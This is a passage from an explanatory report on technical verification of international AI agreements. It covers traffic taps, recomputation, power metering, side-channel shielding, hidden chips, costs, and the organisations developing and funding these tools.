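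Daily wipes are more useful when combined with a bandwidth limit. At 10 megabytes per second, a complete update to a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, would take about 28 hours to leave a rack, so the next wipe would erase it before the transfer finished.

### Measuring the power

Every operation uses energy, so a power meter might reveal undeclared work. If the meter is outside the chips, the operator's software can't change its readings. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden computation a perfect meter could miss.

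The amount of energy used per operation varies. Measurements on an A100 ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending mainly on the number format. Even within one common 16-bit format, the figure ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mostly because of the numbers being multiplied. A verifier therefore can't tell from the total energy whether the declared work used all of it or whether something else used part of it.

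Two limits apply to the hidden work. It can use only the energy that the verifier can't attribute, and it has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Kimpson and colleagues express the result as

β = min(*s* × *h* + *b*, γ × (1 − *h*)),

where β is the hidden work as a share of the machine's capacity and *h* is the share that the declared work uses. The term *s* stands for the uncertainty about the energy per operation, *b* for the uncertainty about the power the chip draws when idle, and γ for how much faster the hidden work could run in a simpler number format. On the A100, *s* is about 2.14, *b* about 0.26 and γ is 2. With *h* = 0.42, both limits come to about 1.16, which is the worst case. The result can exceed 1 because simpler operations run faster than the declared ones.

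This is an upper limit that a real machine might not reach. In a test schedule Kimpson and colleagues built, the hidden work came to at least 41% of capacity, still far too much for an agreement to tolerate. But when the verifier could also re-run the declared work under the observed operating conditions and the operator faced the tightest restrictions, the limit fell to 5.9%. That is close to the 5% threshold, though it would still be 11,800 chips at a site with 200,000. Power meters are therefore much more informative alongside recomputation than alone. The measurements come from a single chip and its built-in energy counter, so the figures for a whole data centre could differ.

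Training alternates between calculation and communication, so a verifier could also look for that pattern in the power readings. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested three ways of doing this on seven control workloads. All three mislabelled five non-training workloads as training in at least 97% of recordings. They reliably detected one of the two real training workloads, but two of the three methods missed the other about half the time. Inspectors could use such readings to decide where to look more closely, but the readings are weak evidence of a violation.

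### Closing the other routes out

Recorded traffic is complete only if data has no way out except the tapped cable. MIRI surveyed published research on side channels, which carry signals by radio, sound, power lines or cooling water. Without defences, some of these routes can carry megabits per second. MIRI also estimated what it would take to limit them to a few kilobits per second.

The estimate relies on a standard formula from information theory, the Shannon–Hartley theorem:

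*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*).

Here *C* is the most information a channel can carry per second, *B* is the width of its frequency band, and *S*/*N* is the ratio of signal strength to noise strength. To limit a one-gigahertz band to one kilobit per second, the defender has to make the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. Metal enclosures weaken the signal, and jammers add noise. According to MIRI, some existing enclosures weaken radio signals by a factor of ten billion across most of the relevant frequencies.

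The proposed defences also include sensors, guards and unannounced inspections, and MIRI estimates that the parts would cost less than 1% as much as the monitored hardware. These conclusions come from three weeks of reading and design work, not from a test on a real data centre. According to the study, inspectors who took equipment apart might not reliably find components a state had hidden well, but the risk of discovery would probably deter many attempts.

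### Machines outside the agreement

These measures apply only to machines that the operator has declared or inspectors have found. A state could comply perfectly in its known data centres and train a forbidden model in a secret one.

The size of the problem depends on how many chips remain outside. If a share *u* of all computing power is unmonitored, and the measures slow training in monitored sites by a factor of *k*, the capacity left for forbidden training is

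*u* + (1 − *u*)/*k*.

In the *Plan A* scenario, governments trace about 98.5% of existing chips, which leaves 1.5%. The AI Futures Project's optimistic estimate for the unmonitored share of the world's computing power is 0.1%. The formula gives these results:

| Slowdown in monitored sites | Capacity left if 1.5% is unmonitored | Capacity left if 0.1% is unmonitored |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 11.3% | 10.1% |
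| 100 times | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 times | 1.6% | 0.2% |

If 1.5% of computing power is hidden, raising the slowdown from 100 to 1,000 achieves little, and the effort would be better spent on finding the hidden chips. The table assumes the worst case, in which every operator cheats and they all pool their capacity.

Supporters of verification answer that finding hidden data centres is a separate task with its own methods. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify AI agreements lists chip tracking as the first of three goals. Inspectors could visit data centres to count the chips and look for tampering, much like the inspections under the START treaties on nuclear weapons. Baker and colleagues add whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence, supplemented by satellite images. A site with thousands of chips needs specialised hardware and a workforce, so a state would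 have to keep many people quiet for months.

Baker and colleagues also consider chips that work only if they are regularly authorised, which would make a hidden data centre useless. But such chips would have to withstand tampering by a state that possesses them, and current security features probably can't. The method would not affect older chips that lack the feature. Export controls could help by keeping new hardware in countries that take part in the agreement.

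Better training methods would let the hidden share do more training. If training efficiency tripled every year, after three years the 1.5% could do as much as 40% of the world's computing power could at the start. How long monitoring can delay a forbidden model therefore depends partly on the pace of research, which inspectors can't measure at a data centre.

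## How close is this to being built, and at what cost?

The equipment on the cable is close to products already on sale, and the recomputation software works in laboratories. The sealed server and the line to the verifier exist only as designs.

| Part | How far along | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Taps at the edge of the data centre | on sale, but without hashing | under 0.01% of the data centre's cost |
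| Taps on optical links inside it | splitters on sale, but untested on the fastest links | about 0.2–1.5% |
| Gateway that cleans the traffic | simulated; a similar device exists in a laboratory | a small team for a few months, for a demonstrator |
| Storage for a year of traffic | on sale | at most €22.5 million for 100,000 chips |
| Recomputation software and chips | demonstrated in laboratories | from a few chips to 1% of the site |
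| Sealed server room | designed | no estimate |
| Link to the verifier | not yet designed in detail | no estimate |

### From the tap to the verifier

Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use network taps. Cankaya cites the German exchange operator Deutsche Börse, which installed 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp trading traffic. These buyers trust their own taps and want to read what the taps record. An inspection needs a tap that gives the verifier only hashes, and Cankaya knew of no commercial product that does this.

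The hashing itself should be cheap. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one configurable chip costing about $4,000 could hash 410 gigabits per second using 13% of its circuits. On their assumptions, a site with 100,000 AI chips sends out at most about 320 gigabits per second.

The 0.01% estimate for taps at the edge, from Cankaya's research note, assumes that total traffic is at most a hundred times the volume of prompts and replies. But nobody has published a breakdown of a large AI data centre's traffic. Even if traffic were ten times that limit and the cost rose in proportion, the taps would still cost only 0.1%.

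Taps inside the building are harder. A splitter takes some of the light from the fibre, and Amodo Design is investigating whether the fastest links still work with the remaining light. Copper cables, which connect machines within a rack, can't be split, so a device has to read the electrical signal and send it on. This takes about 60 nanoseconds with current chips and needs the cooperation of the company that makes them. Cankaya expects at least a year of preparation before anyone could manufacture copper taps.

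The existing device closest to the gateway is NetWarden, which researchers at Rice University built by reprogramming a commercial network switch. It removes hidden messages from packet headers and timing, but it assumes that everyone trusts the switch. Cankaya and colleagues simulated parts of their own gateway in Python at about 39 megabits per second, and a full-sized site would need roughly 8,000 times that speed. They don't regard this as a serious obstacle, because Google already processes 37 gigabits per second in software on a single ordinary server, so about nine such servers could keep up.

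An agreement between rivals would probably need a gateway with its logic built into fixed circuits, which are harder to sabotage than a programmable switch. Nobody had built such a gateway when Cankaya published the reference design in June 2026, and Cankaya named building one as the engineering problem most ready to start on. A demonstrator could consist of one AI server, one gateway and one checking server. Cankaya and colleagues expect the parts to cost less than the engineers' time.

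Storage needs no new technology. A year of traffic from 100,000 AI chips would fill 45,000 hard drives of 28 terabytes each. At about €500 per drive, the early-2026 price, the drives would cost €22.5 million, or €225 per chip. This excludes the servers that hold the drives, their electricity and any backup copies, but it is based on Cankaya and colleagues' upper bound for the traffic. The verifier's hashes would need another 200 petabytes, or about €3.6 million in drives, if each packet had its own hash. If each hash covered 150 packets, those drives would cost about €24,000.

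An operator could avoid most of this by regenerating the traffic when challenged. Cankaya cites forthcoming research in which special networking software produced identical packets on every run, across several machines.

The recomputation software has the strongest test results. Researchers have shown that they can tell a false output from rounding noise, and in some cases reproduce the output bit for bit. But Cankaya's emulator is a proof of concept that nobody has optimised for speed. Laboratory tests also start from clean prompts and replies, whereas a working system would have to extract them from months-old packets, using a manifest that an operator might have falsified.

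No one has built the sealed room, although most of its parts are ordinary computers and optical components. Shielding could be a bottleneck if many sites needed it at once. Manufacturers assemble and test the best power-cable filters mostly by hand and in small numbers, so Cankaya wants a simpler design that factories could mass-produce.

The link to the verifier is the least developed part. Cankaya has not settled where the verifier's equipment would go, and suggests it might be in or near the operator's building. That would shorten the cable that both sides have to guard, but put more of the verifier's equipment within the operator's reach.

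### Which work is behind schedule

Amodo Design has published a status report on 17 pieces of engineering work that taps and recomputation require. *Fides*, an open-source software project, summarises the report as four active, six not started, seven not on track and one uncertain, which adds up to 18. The individual grades are more informative. *Fides* and Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* between them give grades for 12 of the 17:

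| Grade | Work |
|---|---|
| Active | recomputation algorithms; ways round irreproducible inference |
| Not started | new types of tap and bandwidth limits; reproducible inference software; reproducible network traffic; attacks on recomputation by a test team |
| Not on track | security of the recomputation server; reporting of results; secure installation of taps; physical security and audits; wardens against side channels |
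| Uncertain | memory wipes |

A few researchers with rented chips can do the kind of work now under way. Most of the work that is lagging needs a building, special hardware or people paid to break in. It is hard to predict when the system could be ready, because the sealed room's secrecy depends on the security work, and a successful attack could force the designers to start again.

The published time estimates cover much less than a finished system. A demonstration gateway would take a few months to build, and Lucid Computing has planned 18 months for its current tests on two servers. Cankaya's design goal is a system that operators could install within weeks or months of an agreement, assuming that suppliers are already making the parts.

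### What the estimates add up to

If an operator tapped the edge of its data centre, stored a year of traffic, shielded the building and set aside 1% of its computing power for re-runs, the total would be under about 3% of the site's cost, since the estimates for storage and shielding are each below 1%. This is within Cankaya's 10% limit but possibly above the preferred 1%. Taps inside the building could add another 1.5%. If the verifier needed only 10,000 checks a day, the re-runs would cost almost nothing and the total would fall to around 2% or less.

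These figures do not include the cost of guards, inspectors or checking that every cable is where the plans show it. Those costs depend more on the number of buildings than on the number of chips.

Almost all the figures come from the system's designers, Cankaya and a small group of collaborators. Most are based on prices of existing equipment and stated assumptions, which other engineers can check, but none comes from a completed installation. The hardware estimates could be wrong by a factor of two without changing the conclusion that the equipment is affordable. The cost of making the sealed room secure enough for two rival governments is much more uncertain.

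### Who is building and funding it

Tom Milton, who runs Amodo Design, estimates in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (2026) that only about 15 engineers in the world work full-time on this kind of verification. Milton counts fewer than a dozen projects, of which fewer than three have more than five full-time staff. Milton puts total spending on the technical research at less than £15 million, possibly as little as £5 million. If that is right, the field has spent less than the hard drives for one large data centre would cost. Milton acknowledges that Amodo Design would benefit from more funding, so there is reason for some caution about the figures.

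Amodo Design's single-rack pilot in Sheffield is the closest project to the system described here. It uses the tolerant comparison that Karvonen and colleagues developed. Amodo Design says it is also working on packet hashing, power analysis and memory wipes.

Lucid Computing is preparing a harder security test, but its first version doesn't use recomputation. The company is fitting equipment to two servers, each with eight NVIDIA H100 chips, at a government-funded research institute that uses them for real work. The equipment is meant to show where the chips are, how the operator uses them and which model they have loaded. It relies on enclaves, power readings and network measurements, and never keeps the full copy of the traffic that recomputation would need.

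The institute's team decides how to attack the system, and Lucid Computing doesn't see the plan in advance. The team will try to forge attestations, falsify power readings, smuggle data out through the network and tamper with the machines. Lucid Computing intends to build a recomputation prototype that partner institutes can attack in the same way. It says that its system is not ready for a treaty and that nobody has worked out how to scale up from two servers to 100,000 chips.

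The money comes partly from philanthropy. In May 2026, FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and the Center for AI Safety held a workshop for more than 100 researchers and engineers. FAR.AI's summary, *AViD Workshop 2026*, announces quick research grants from the organisers and an incubator for new organisations, run by the funder Coefficient Giving. It also reports that Amodo Design, Lucid Computing and the research institute RAND were hiring people to build prototypes. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, initiated a smaller workshop, described in *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, where about 40 people met to plan the work.

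### What the *Fides* software can show

*Fides* lets anyone try parts of the procedure on an ordinary computer. It simulates a machine declared to run only inference, commits to a record of the machine's activity in a Merkle tree, and then checks a random sample. In one demonstration, the machine runs an undeclared training step in each reporting period. Each check has about a 46% chance of detecting it, so the chance of escaping ten checks is 0.54¹⁰, or about 0.2%. In the example run, the third check detected it.

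This is a useful test of the software's logic, but it provides no evidence about real data centres, because the activity records are simulated and the program that classifies them as training or inference is deliberately simple. The project's documentation states both limits. The commitments also cover a record that the monitored machine itself produces, so a dishonest operator could leave the training step out of it. An independent tap on the cable is supposed to prevent this.

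*Fides* also contains new versions of TOPLOC and Token-DiFR, two published methods for checking outputs. Its developer wrote these versions after reading the original code. They could help other programmers understand the methods, but they aren't compatible with the originals. Six of Amodo Design's 17 pieces of work are purely physical, such as shielding and installing taps, so no software project can advance them.

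### Who is asking for it

The most visible demand comes from people who work at AI companies. In an open letter of 28 July 2026, more than 1,000 of them asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for recomputation specifically. Milton also quotes the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind as saying they would prefer slower progress if others could be held to it too, and reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have expressed interest in verification.

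The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that the US speed up the development of verification technology. According to Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, measures of this kind should cost little or bring clear benefits even if AI systems never take over AI research. Verification research fits that test fairly well, since a government can pay for prototypes without committing itself to a treaty.

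Milton wants the British government to set up a verification team in its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. The team would begin by reviewing existing pilots and trying to disguise training as inference. Milton wrote in August 2026 that a paper from this work could be the first public one on such schemes to have a government collaborator. Governments had therefore been little involved in the technical work by then, though the proposed system would need two of them to design, guard and trust it together.

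### Easier first uses

Checking is much easier if the parties are not rival states. A customer who pays for an openly available model can download the weights and re-run some of its own prompts, without a tap or a sealed room. The provider has to supply the random seeds for the comparison to detect small differences, but it doesn't have to reveal anyone else's data.

Checking outputs is most needed in networks where strangers rent out their machines to run models, and users have no prior reason to trust any particular machine. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) develops a way to do this. A cheat in such a network can usually gain only a little money, so occasional checks and a modest penalty may be enough.

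If the model is secret, the customer can't do the re-run itself. An outside auditor could do it in an enclave, or the company could supply a cryptographic proof. Participants at FAR.AI's workshop were particularly interested in proving which version of a model is running, which FAR.AI considers technically feasible and commercially useful. If a company changes a model after outside experts have tested it, the test results may no longer apply, and a re-run could reveal the change.

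A company could also check its own machines to find out whether an employee or intruder had altered a model. Because the company would be both operator and verifier, a single trusted server could re-run the sampled traffic, and staff could investigate every mismatch without a diplomatic dispute.

A regulator checking a willing company falls between these cases and the treaty. The regulator could place one server on the company's premises and accept an enclave from a chip maker that both trust. This would leave out the hardest part, defending the server against two governments at once. The regulator would still learn how often honest replies fail the check, how complete the company's records are and how much staff time each unexplained mismatch takes.

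Between 1988 and 1990, Britain held practice weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites to find out whether it could prove compliance without revealing secrets. Milton suggests using the country's new AI data centres and public supercomputers for the same purpose. Such an exercise would need no agreement with a rival, and it could provide the error rates that negotiators would need to set thresholds and fault budgets.
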